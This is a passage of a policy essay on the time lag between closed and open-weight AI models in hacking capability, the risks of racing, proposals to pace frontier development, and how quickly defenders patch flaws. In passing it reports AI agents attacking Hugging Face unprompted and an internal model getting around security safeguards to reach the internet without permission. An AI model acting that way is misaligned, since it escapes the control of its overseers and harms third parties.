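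Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would look much weaker if a restriction held back dangerous models for another year without spreading to ordinary research, and spending on resilience rose in the meantime. It would look stronger if licensing rules kept widening and open models were still only a few months behind.

### Time that nobody uses

The lag also does little for an organisation that spends it waiting. *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security* (Martin, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the open letter on cyber defence that OpenAI published in August. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, agrees with James Lyne, head of the training organisation SANS, that the letter says little about how the work should be done or who should do it. Martin thinks it fair to criticise AI companies for rushing out products that create problems and then writing letters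 asking governments and the security industry to solve them.

In the formula, the objection is that D(L) stays near zero however long L is. This assumes that warnings don't lead to work. The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Glasswing are the best evidence against that assumption, but someone still has to write a fix for each flaw, and every user has to install it. The programme also began with a small group of organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor call it important but insufficient for the schools, hospitals and small government agencies that have the weakest defences. The lag could easily have protected a browser maker without helping a rural clinic.

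Records of installed fixes would show how far the complaint is justified. If hospitals and water companies outside the programme were running noticeably safer systems when GLM-5.3's weights came out on 28 August than on 7 April, the delay did protect them. Security improvements other than new patches would also count. A contributor to Lawfare argued in May that organisations would gain more from security fundamentals that limit the damage from any flaw than from patching faster.

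Even months that defenders waste have some value, because attackers don't yet have the open model. This value is the first term of the formula, and it is zero only if open models add no harm. A sceptic therefore can't take every argument to its extreme at the same time. For example, if an open-weight Mythos would have been nearly harmless, it hardly matters that a hospital spent the summer doing nothing.

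## The case for keeping closed models ahead, and the costs of racing

The main reason for wanting closed models to stay ahead is that, while a dangerous ability exists only in closed models, their developers can refuse it to people who would misuse it. Supporters also argue that a developer with a lead can spend the extra time on safety, and that careful companies have more influence on the industry when they lead it. But companies usually get ahead by going faster, and faster progress at the frontier can make dangerous abilities arrive sooner for everyone.

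### Safeguards and who controls access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping AI that could help build weapons of mass destruction away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It adapts three methods from the control of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Compute security tracks high-end AI chips through export licences, inspections and chips that report their own location. Information security protects model weights and research ideas from theft and leaks. AI security puts safeguards on the models that the public can use.

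Most of those safeguards require the developer to control access. They include refusal training, filters, and "circuit breakers" that interrupt the model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Each layer is imperfect, but an attacker has to get through all of them, and Hendrycks and colleagues report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Identity checks also let a company give verified users, such as virologists, access to hazardous capabilities instead of refusing everyone, and withdraw it from anyone who abuses it.

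Hendrycks and colleagues think that publishing weights that could help someone build bioweapons may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than states to make these weapons. They propose an international agreement not to release the weights of any model as skilled as an expert virologist.

Such an agreement would govern a company's decision to publish, which is what ends the lag, but it would become harder to keep as training costs fall. Toner reads the strategy as an attempt to restrict access indefinitely, but Hendrycks and colleagues write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and gives governments time to harden infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. On that reading, they differ from her mainly in how much restriction they would accept to gain time. Their proposal to license and track high-end chips goes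 well beyond the limited delays she supports.

Their nonproliferation plan also isn't meant to beat China. They think a state that raced for a monopoly on advanced AI should expect its rivals to sabotage its data centres, and they advise superpowers to compete in chip and drone manufacturing instead.

### A lead as time to spend

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He calls this pacing, and distinguishes it from halting development. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could have learned little from the extra time. Current models, he writes, offer endless material for studying what goes wrong. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research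 and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to.

Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used it to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model does what its developers intend. No company has a lead that long. Amodei wrote in November that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". In June, David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, put the US lead over China at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Epoch AI estimates the open-weight lag on general tests at about four months. A company that slowed down alone for a year would probably lose its lead long before the year ended.

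Amodei therefore wants others to slow down too. In his plan, companies first give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so that the evaluators can check whether the companies keep their promises. Companies in democratic countries then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He says coordination would give developers the time without the US losing its lead.

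### Setting norms from the front

Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* how a careful company might change its competitors' behavior. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done this, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this process a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best for the company in the lead.

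This is the weakest of the arguments for a lead. Amodei concedes that it also works to some extent from behind, and that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging competitors to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the best current practices badly inadequate. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice to fit in, which could mislead the companies that hear about it.

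Open-weight developers can follow such norms only in part. They can copy a competitor's testing or delay a release, but not its identity checks.

### How acceleration changes the lag

Suppose a closed model first reaches a dangerous capability in month 12 and an open-weight model reaches it in month 18. The lag is

L = 18 − 12 = 6 months

Now the leading closed developer speeds up and gets there in month 9 instead of month 12. If open developers work independently, they still arrive in month 18, and the lag grows to nine months. If they follow the closed developer at a fixed interval, they arrive in month 15, so the lag stays at six months and both arrive three months sooner.

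The two cases are ends of a range. Let a be the number of months by which the leader speeds up, and p the share of that gain that open developers also make. Then

new lag = L + (1 − p) × a

new open date = t_open − p × a

With a = 3 and p = 0.5, the lag grows to 7.5 months, but the open model arrives at month 16.5 instead of month 18. If the leader's success attracts so much money that open developers speed up more than the leader did, p is above 1 and the lag shrinks.

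| Case | Closed model (month) | Open model (month) | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| Leader speeds up, open developers independent | 9 | 18 | 9 |
| Leader speeds up, open developers follow | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Leader slows down, open developers independent | 15 | 18 | 3 |
| Leader slows down, open developers follow | 15 | 21 | 6 |
| Only open developers slow down | 12 | 21 | 9 |

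Whether an organization gains from acceleration depends on whether its preparation requires the closed model. A hospital that will finish replacing its old software in month 17, without using the new model, is ready a month early at the starting point. If the leader speeds up by three months and open developers follow, the hospital is two months late. A browser maker that needs seven months of work with the closed model is a month late at the starting point. The same acceleration makes it two months early if open developers don't follow, but leaves it a month late if they do.

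Racing to lengthen the lag therefore works only if p is low, and even then it doesn't help the hospital. Published research and distillation raise p, because followers learn from what the leader has done. Shortages of money or chips lower it, since a company that can't get more chips can't speed up when a competitor does. If the lag stayed the same in months while the frontier moved faster, that would suggest a high p.

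### Why close rivals give up safety

Racing may also make the leading systems less safe. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so cutting precautions makes a team faster. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

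A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses

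s = μ/(e × n)

or complete safety if that number is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take every precaution, while five still run a 60% risk.

The effect of closeness appears when every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's margin over the second team Δ. To win, the second team would have to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, where s is the leader's level, and that is roughly what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team has no reason to gamble as long as

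s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk of disaster, and one that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk. With μ = 1 and e = 1, the average risk for two teams rises from 50% to about 67% when they know their own and each other's capabilities.

More competitors usually increase the risk, because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. The one exception is when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough compared with risk-taking. Adding teams then lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

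These percentages follow from invented numbers, so they aren't forecasts. The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that all teams dislike one another equally, and that each chooses its safety level once. It also assumes that capability is a matter of luck and that teams can go faster only by taking fewer precautions, though real companies can also buy chips and hire researchers. It leaves out misuse by people who later download an AI model.

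Even so, both sides can use the model. Its result, s = Δ/e, supports the idea that a company with a comfortable lead can be careful, but the model takes that lead as given. If a company races to widen its lead and its rivals speed up in response, Δ may end up where it started. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a similar pressure between states, where officials afraid of falling behind might accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of an AI system. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

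### Slowing down later, or holding others back

One reply to the racing objection is that a leader can go fast now and slow down when the dangerous point comes. If open developers are independent, slowing down by three months cuts the lag in the example from six months to three. The open model doesn't arrive any sooner, so the hospital loses nothing, but the browser maker loses three months with the closed model. A developer can avoid that loss by finishing the model and restricting who uses it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This gives outside defenders more time, but it doesn't help if the danger comes from training the model or using it inside the company.

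The leader also has to recognise the dangerous point and trust its rivals to slow down too. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) lists three obstacles: companies haven't agreed on what counts as a slower pace, methods for verifying compliance are immature, and antitrust law may prevent them from coordinating. Leicht thinks almost as much risk would remain if even one major developer kept going. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, although Singer thinks that position could change if Chinese companies find similar dangers in their own models.

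Another reply is to keep the lead by holding others back. In the last row of the table, this lengthens the lag to nine months, and nothing dangerous arrives earlier. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei argued against selling advanced chips to China while China is still several years behind the US in mass-producing them. Protecting research secrets and weights could have a similar effect, but only on competitors who would otherwise have used them. Hendrycks and colleagues think secrecy good enough to stop a superpower is implausible. It could take years to achieve, and it would drive away the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies.

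Holding China back also complicates any agreement with it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the US should be ready to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. Amodei wants a coordinated slowdown that preserves the American lead, a condition China seems to have little reason to accept.

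### Whether companies have spent their lead

In 2026 some companies did start to accept delays for the sake of caution. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations for 63 days before it released a model of the same class to the public. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). An endorsement requires little of a company, but OpenAI also delayed training its most powerful models that month, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet without permission, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

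Anthropic went further in November, though no incident had forced it to. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company delayed the main training run for its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve their alignment and protect their weights. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improve, and is moving more than 100 staff, including several senior leaders, from capability work to safety and security. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on improving future ones.

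A six-week delay is a real sacrifice when competitors are a few months behind. Epoch AI puts the open-weight lag at four months, so the lag would shrink by more than a third if every closed developer waited six weeks and open developers didn't. One company's delay has no effect on the lag if another closed developer reaches the same capability first. Six weeks is also much shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Weeks before he announced the delay, Anthropic said that AI was dramatically speeding up its research, by the company's own threshold, so it may wait six weeks and still reach the next capability sooner than it would have at last year's pace. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

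Sceptics point to Anthropic's position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that the company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting every company's pace would suit a sincere leader and a self-interested one equally well, so asking for a limit is weak evidence of motive. A delay that a company imposes only on itself is better evidence, because competitors can use the time to catch up. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead many times. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't. A harder test would come if a competitor overtook Anthropic before January and Anthropic still wasn't satisfied that its next model was safe to train.

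## Is the delay shrinking?

Estimates of the lag on general tests fell from about a year in 2024 to three or four months in 2025 and 2026. Part of that fall comes from a change in how researchers measure the lag, and the estimates on general tests have shown no clear trend since. For hacking, AISI measured a narrower gap in mid-2026 than in 2025.

### General tests

The figure of about a year comes from the Epoch AI report that Time covered in 2024. In October 2025, Epoch AI published a new estimate of 3.5 months (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). But the new figure is an average for January 2023 to October 2025, so it covers much of the period in which the lag was supposed to be a year. It still includes long lags, such as the 14 months or so that DeepSeek-V2 took to catch up with GPT-4.

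Llama 3.1 405B shows how a single release can have several lags. It came out about 16 months after GPT-4 and matched it, but it also matched much newer models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 71 days behind, because a closed model had first reached its score only 71 days earlier. On Epoch AI's index, it was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model, so there was no gap for a few weeks. An average over many capability levels includes both the long wait for GPT-4's level and the shorter waits for the later levels that Llama passed at the same time.

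In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January. Its index combines many benchmarks and counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open model had to score higher, the estimate would be six months. This two-month difference is larger than the half-month rise between the October and May estimates, so that rise doesn't show that the lag was growing.

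The measured lag also depends on the day of measurement. On 3 December 2026, Raschka put the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 93 days behind the closed frontier. The gap had been 64 days when the weights came out on 4 November, and it then grew by a day each day. Measuring on release day therefore gives the shortest lag, while Epoch AI's May estimate averages over the time between releases.

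Raschka's release-day figures don't fall steadily. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The best US open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. Planners who use that gap of nearly six months would overestimate the window, because attackers can also download the Chinese models.

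### Hacking tests

AISI measures hacking ability in two ways. It gives models 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. A technical person with little security experience could do the 18 easiest, while the eight hardest call for an expert with ten or more years of experience. Each model gets five attempts per task. AISI also runs models ten times through "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

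On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well in June 2026 as the best closed models released four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. In the simulated network, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. These two results give AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag, compared with six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulations than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls in a simulation lacks hacking skill or just can't follow a long plan.

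The range describes only the best open model. DeepSeek's V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but in the network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was behind the closed frontier even at release.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, reached a similar result for the open model GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its hacking ability comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and its overall ability comparable to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

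Kimi K3 followed in July. UK AISI and CAISI (2026) jointly tested it and found it stronger than GLM-5.2 but well below the best closed models. It reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. On ExploitBench, where models try to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A score of zero shows that the lag hadn't ended, but not how long it was. The lag roughly ended soon afterwards. According to Fasano and colleagues, GLM-5.3 approached Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

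The lag looks longer on Epoch AI's hacking index, which covers a wider set of tests. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3 matched the score the closed frontier had reached on the index six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI and AISI measure the lag differently, so this October figure does not show that the gap has widened since AISI's estimate of four to seven months. Six to seven months before GLM-5.3's release was about February 2026, and on AISI's short tasks the older GLM-5.2 had already matched models from that month.

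*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* uses a third measure, how long a task takes human experts. By that measure, GLM-5, an open model from February 2026, is 5.7 months behind.

| Published | Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General tests, average since 2023 | 3.5 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General tests, average since January | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
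| July 2026 | CAISI | General tests, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months (short tasks), almost 7 (network) |
| October 2026 | Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days (64 at release) |

### Tests that developers can train for

In the forum comparison of 17 benchmarks, open models were four to six months behind the frontier on public benchmarks, which anyone can download, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. One likely reason for the difference is that some developers train on public test questions or adjust their models until the scores go up. But the private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there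 can make a model look worse than it is.

CAISI avoided that problem by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores. It still found that GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by much more on a private test than on a public one. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of fixing real software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on PortBench it was significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Gaps in points don't convert directly into months, since the two tests differ in difficulty, but a user who relied on the public test would have expected GLM-5.2 to code much better than it did on PortBench.

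Old tests cause a related error. In CAISI's results, every model scored between 97% and 100% on one school mathematics contest, including GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Once closed models are near the maximum, open models can only catch up on that test, even if they remain far behind at harder work. For this reason, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, treat each benchmark as specific to its era and warn against using one set to compare models from every year.

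Safety planners need to know the lag in the dangerous skill itself, measured on tasks that developers couldn't train for. A short lag on school mathematics is very little help to a hospital trying to predict when attackers will have a better tool. AISI's comparison comes closest because it tests hacking directly, on AISI's own tasks and networks. Public hacking tests still have some value, because a model that has practised on flaws in Chrome's engine may get an inflated score on ExploitBench but may also have become better at attacking Chrome.

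### Stronger models that nobody outside can use

All of these figures start from a closed model that the researchers could test or look up. Raschka counts only publicly available models and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The 95-day lag for Kimi K3 starts on 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. By then Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for weeks. If Mythos Preview already exceeded Kimi K3's score, as seems likely, the lag was 111 days from Anthropic's announcement and 153 days from the start of internal use.

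Companies may be holding back their best models for longer without anyone outside noticing. If so, a lag measured from public releases can shrink while the real lag stays the same.

### Better tools and more attempts

A model's score also depends on the software around it and on how much work it is allowed to do. *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), published on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes a tool in which one AI agent coordinates a structured search for software flaws. The tool's developer used it to reproduce the kind of flaw-finding results that had drawn attention to frontier models. The developer also used it with Claude Opus 4.6, the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5.1 to find previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

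Epoch AI dates GLM-5.1 to 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The lag in the ability to find at least some new flaws may therefore have been close to zero, though people needed a good tool to see it. The result doesn't show that GLM-5.1 equals Mythos Preview, because it doesn't compare how many flaws each could find in the same code or how often each could exploit them. But it is a mild case of what Toner worried about, a technique that makes models already on people's computers more dangerous.

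Longer runs can have a similar effect. In *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, the closed model GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 hours. The researchers reran its failures with a limit of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), and the figure rose to 10.5 hours. Task length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and at that pace an improvement of this size would take about ten months. If open models gain as much from longer runs, an attacker willing to pay for them could reach a given level of capability well before open models show it on a standard test.

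Open models make those extra attempts cheap. AISI estimates that a full-length run in its simulated network costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. On short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28.

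Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of its ten runs, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. If Kimi K3's true success rate is 10% and each run is independent, an attacker who runs it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. A real company might notice the failed attempts, whereas the simulation has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. So the lag is shorter for completing the attack occasionally than for completing it reliably, and how much that helps an attacker depends on how many failures the target overlooks.

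Better tools and bigger budgets also improve closed models, so they don't necessarily narrow the gap between the best closed and open models. But they bring forward the date when an open model gains a given dangerous capability, and most plans for preventing misuse focus on that date.

### The same months can cover more capability

A lag that stays constant in months can hide a growing difference in ability. Suppose the length of task that models can handle doubles every d months, and open models follow L months behind. Closed models can then handle tasks that are

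2^(L/d)

times as long. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of 9.8 months for hacking since 2019, and 5.7 months for models released since 2024. With a lag of 5.7 months, closed models are ahead by a factor of about 1.5 at the slower pace and 2 at the faster one. If the doubling time fell to three months, which is only a supposition, the same lag would mean a factor of 3.7.

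The lag could shrink without open models getting closer to closed models in ability. The midpoints of AISI's two ranges are 8 months for 2025 and 5.5 months for July 2026. If the doubling time fell from 5.7 to 3.9 months in between, closed models would be ahead by the same factor at both dates.

Faster progress gives defenders who have the closed model a bigger advantage over attackers who have only the open one. But each new open release also increases attackers' capabilities by more, and organisations without access to the closed model have no more time than before to prepare.

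### What the trend supports

AISI's figures are the best evidence that the lag has shrunk, because AISI used the same 70 tasks to compare models over time. But there are only two measurements, and their ranges overlap between six and seven months. The 2026 range also predates any open model that could repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April, and AISI says its result can't predict whether one would. The forum comparison instead found that the gap was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and has grown since, on both public and private benchmarks.

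A defender can reasonably plan for an open model to match a newly released closed one at hacking in four to seven months, and sooner for particular tasks if someone builds a good tool. The evidence doesn't justify extrapolating the trend to a lag of zero, or counting on a return to the one-year lag that people expected in 2024. None of these estimates covers biological weapons, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking results, so a government stockpiling masks can't assume that it has the same four to seven months.

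## Do defenders need more time than the delay gives?

Defending software against a new hacking capability takes five steps. Someone has to learn that the capability exists, find the weaknesses it exposes, write fixes, ship them in an update, and get users to install it. The time needed is

T = t_learn + t_find + t_fix + t_ship + t_install

and the defence is ready if T is shorter than the lag, which AISI put at four to seven months for hacking. The steps overlap, since a developer can ship some fixes while still looking for other flaws, so the sum describes the last flaw in a batch. In 2026 the search turned out to be quick. Checking, repairing and installing took longer, and how much longer depended largely on who controlled the software.

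### How long each step takes

Organisations outside Project Glasswing learned of Mythos Preview on 7 April, 42 days after its first internal use.

Anthropic and some 50 partners then found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them serious. But people have to check the possible flaws a model finds, and that is much slower. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that after six months of scanning open-source projects, the company had over 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000 by hand. At that rate, about 1,000 a month, reviewing the other 23,000 would take nearly two years, even if the scans found nothing more.

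Anthropic said in May that serious flaws in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average. By then, developers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. The average covers only flaws that have been fixed, so it leaves out the slow cases. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers patched over 2,100 flaws with Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model that is less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic says this is because open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers, who also have to coordinate with whoever found the flaw. AI can write many of the fixes, but people still need to review them. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) cites work by the security companies 1Password and Veracode showing that AI-written patches can introduce new risks.

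*Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of what attackers can do with published fixes, has the best figure for how long fixes take to ship. Across 18 Firefox fixes, the median time from a fix appearing in public source code to the release containing it was 19 days. Microsoft ships most Windows fixes once a month.

The time needed to install a patch varies most. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that updates company computers, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of enrolled devices and forces a restart on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider that fast, and say patching company software usually takes many weeks or months. Infosecurity Magazine reported in October that the rating company Moody's had found that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch. Industrial controllers, medical devices and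 internet-connected gadgets take even longer, because their operators may have to wait for a scheduled maintenance stop or for firmware that only the manufacturer can supply.

The table adds up these figures. It allows 30 days for the search, as in Glasswing's first month, and the two-week average for writing a fix. None of these studies measured how quickly people restart an updated browser, so the week in the first column is an assumption.

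| Step | Self-updating browser | Company software | Industrial or embedded equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the flaw | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Write a fix | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| Ship it | 19 days | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Install it | 7 days | 11 to 90 days | Next maintenance stop |
| Total | 70 days | 85 to 164 days | 74 days plus the wait |

A browser maker that starts on the day of the announcement finishes well within a four-month lag, as does a company with automatic updates. A company that takes three months to install a patch would miss a four-month deadline by about six weeks but meet a seven-month one. GLM-5.3's weights came out 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which would have been three weeks too early for that company.

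Whether industrial plants install a fix in time depends almost entirely on how long they must wait for a chance to install it. Suppose each plant can install updates only during one stop a year, and these stops are spread evenly across the year. If the fix is ready on day 74, about one plant in eight can install it before a four-month lag ends, and a little over one in three before a seven-month lag ends. The rest are late even though everyone before them in the chain was on time.

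Some equipment can't be patched because its manufacturer no longer writes fixes. The only options are to replace it, disconnect it or shield it behind another system. jyn points out that a repaired Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid that runs Windows Server 2012. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* adds that banks, hospitals, logistics companies and power grids depend on much of the same software but differ widely in their capacity to patch it, so a flaw can remain open at a hospital long after a bank has fixed it.

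### What early access achieved in 2026

Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, were attempts to use the lag as Toner recommends. jyn, who doesn't much admire AI companies, credits both with a lot of good, though both later became commercial products.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, had the clearest success. While testing Mythos Preview, it found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla didn't have to rely on outsiders because it owns the code, employs people to fix it and can send updates straight to users.

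Across the whole programme, Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to an Anthropic count reported by The Hacker News in October. Anthropic's own open-source scans found another 5,500. More than 33,000 were serious. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, because only some of the partners answered its survey. But these totals count confirmed flaws, which remain just as dangerous until somebody repairs them.

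Repairs are easiest to track in open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a ledger of what its scans find. Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, recorded the count for May. The later counts come from *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical analysis by the security company VulnCheck.

| Date (2026) | Findings | Marked as fixed |
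|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | 202 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 217 |

Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to developers by 22 May. Security researchers conventionally give a developer 90 days before they publish a flaw, so those developers had until about 20 August. The September count includes 202 fixes, so at most 13% of the reported flaws had a recorded fix by then. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives a much lower repair rate of about 0.6%, which VulnCheck calls a staggering failure. That comparison is too harsh, because most of the findings had never reached the people who would have to fix them.

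The real share of flaws repaired is probably higher. Some developers repair flaws without announcing it, and VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed in the ledger. If all 442 were repaired flaws from the May group, the share would be 28%. Another 1,670 findings were duplicates, some of which other people may already have fixed. Some reports were also wrong and needed no fix. By May, Anthropic had sent out 1,129 reports without checking them, at the developers' request.

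Those unchecked reports also create work for maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Of the 34 he had reviewed, 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor. In May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches. A faster search doesn't shorten T for a project whose maintainers can't keep up with the reports, and it may lengthen it.

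The ledger also seems to leave out the work partners did on their own code. Mozilla fixed more flaws in one version of Firefox than the ledger marks as fixed in seven months. Outsiders can't check most of that private work, which the security expert Bruce Schneier found suspicious. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he complained that almost none of the reported flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to take its word for the rest.

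VulnCheck is also doubtful because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 vulnerabilities it traced to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or developers may have repaired them before anyone hostile found them, as the programme intended. The low number is consistent with both explanations, so we can't tell from it whether Glasswing was worth the effort.

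The record supports the narrower claim that early access worked well for organisations that own their code and can update their users, and poorly for volunteers who received a large number of reports. It also came late for many. Anthropic offered its reduced-safeguard models to a wider range of vetted security teams on 6 October, more than five weeks after GLM-5.3 became available for anyone to download.

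### When a published fix helps the attacker

A repair can itself be dangerous for a while. Once a developer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old code with the new and work out what was wrong. They can then attack everyone who hasn't updated. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. If the gap lasts g days and an attacker needs e days to turn the fix into a working attack, users are exposed for

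max(0, g − e)

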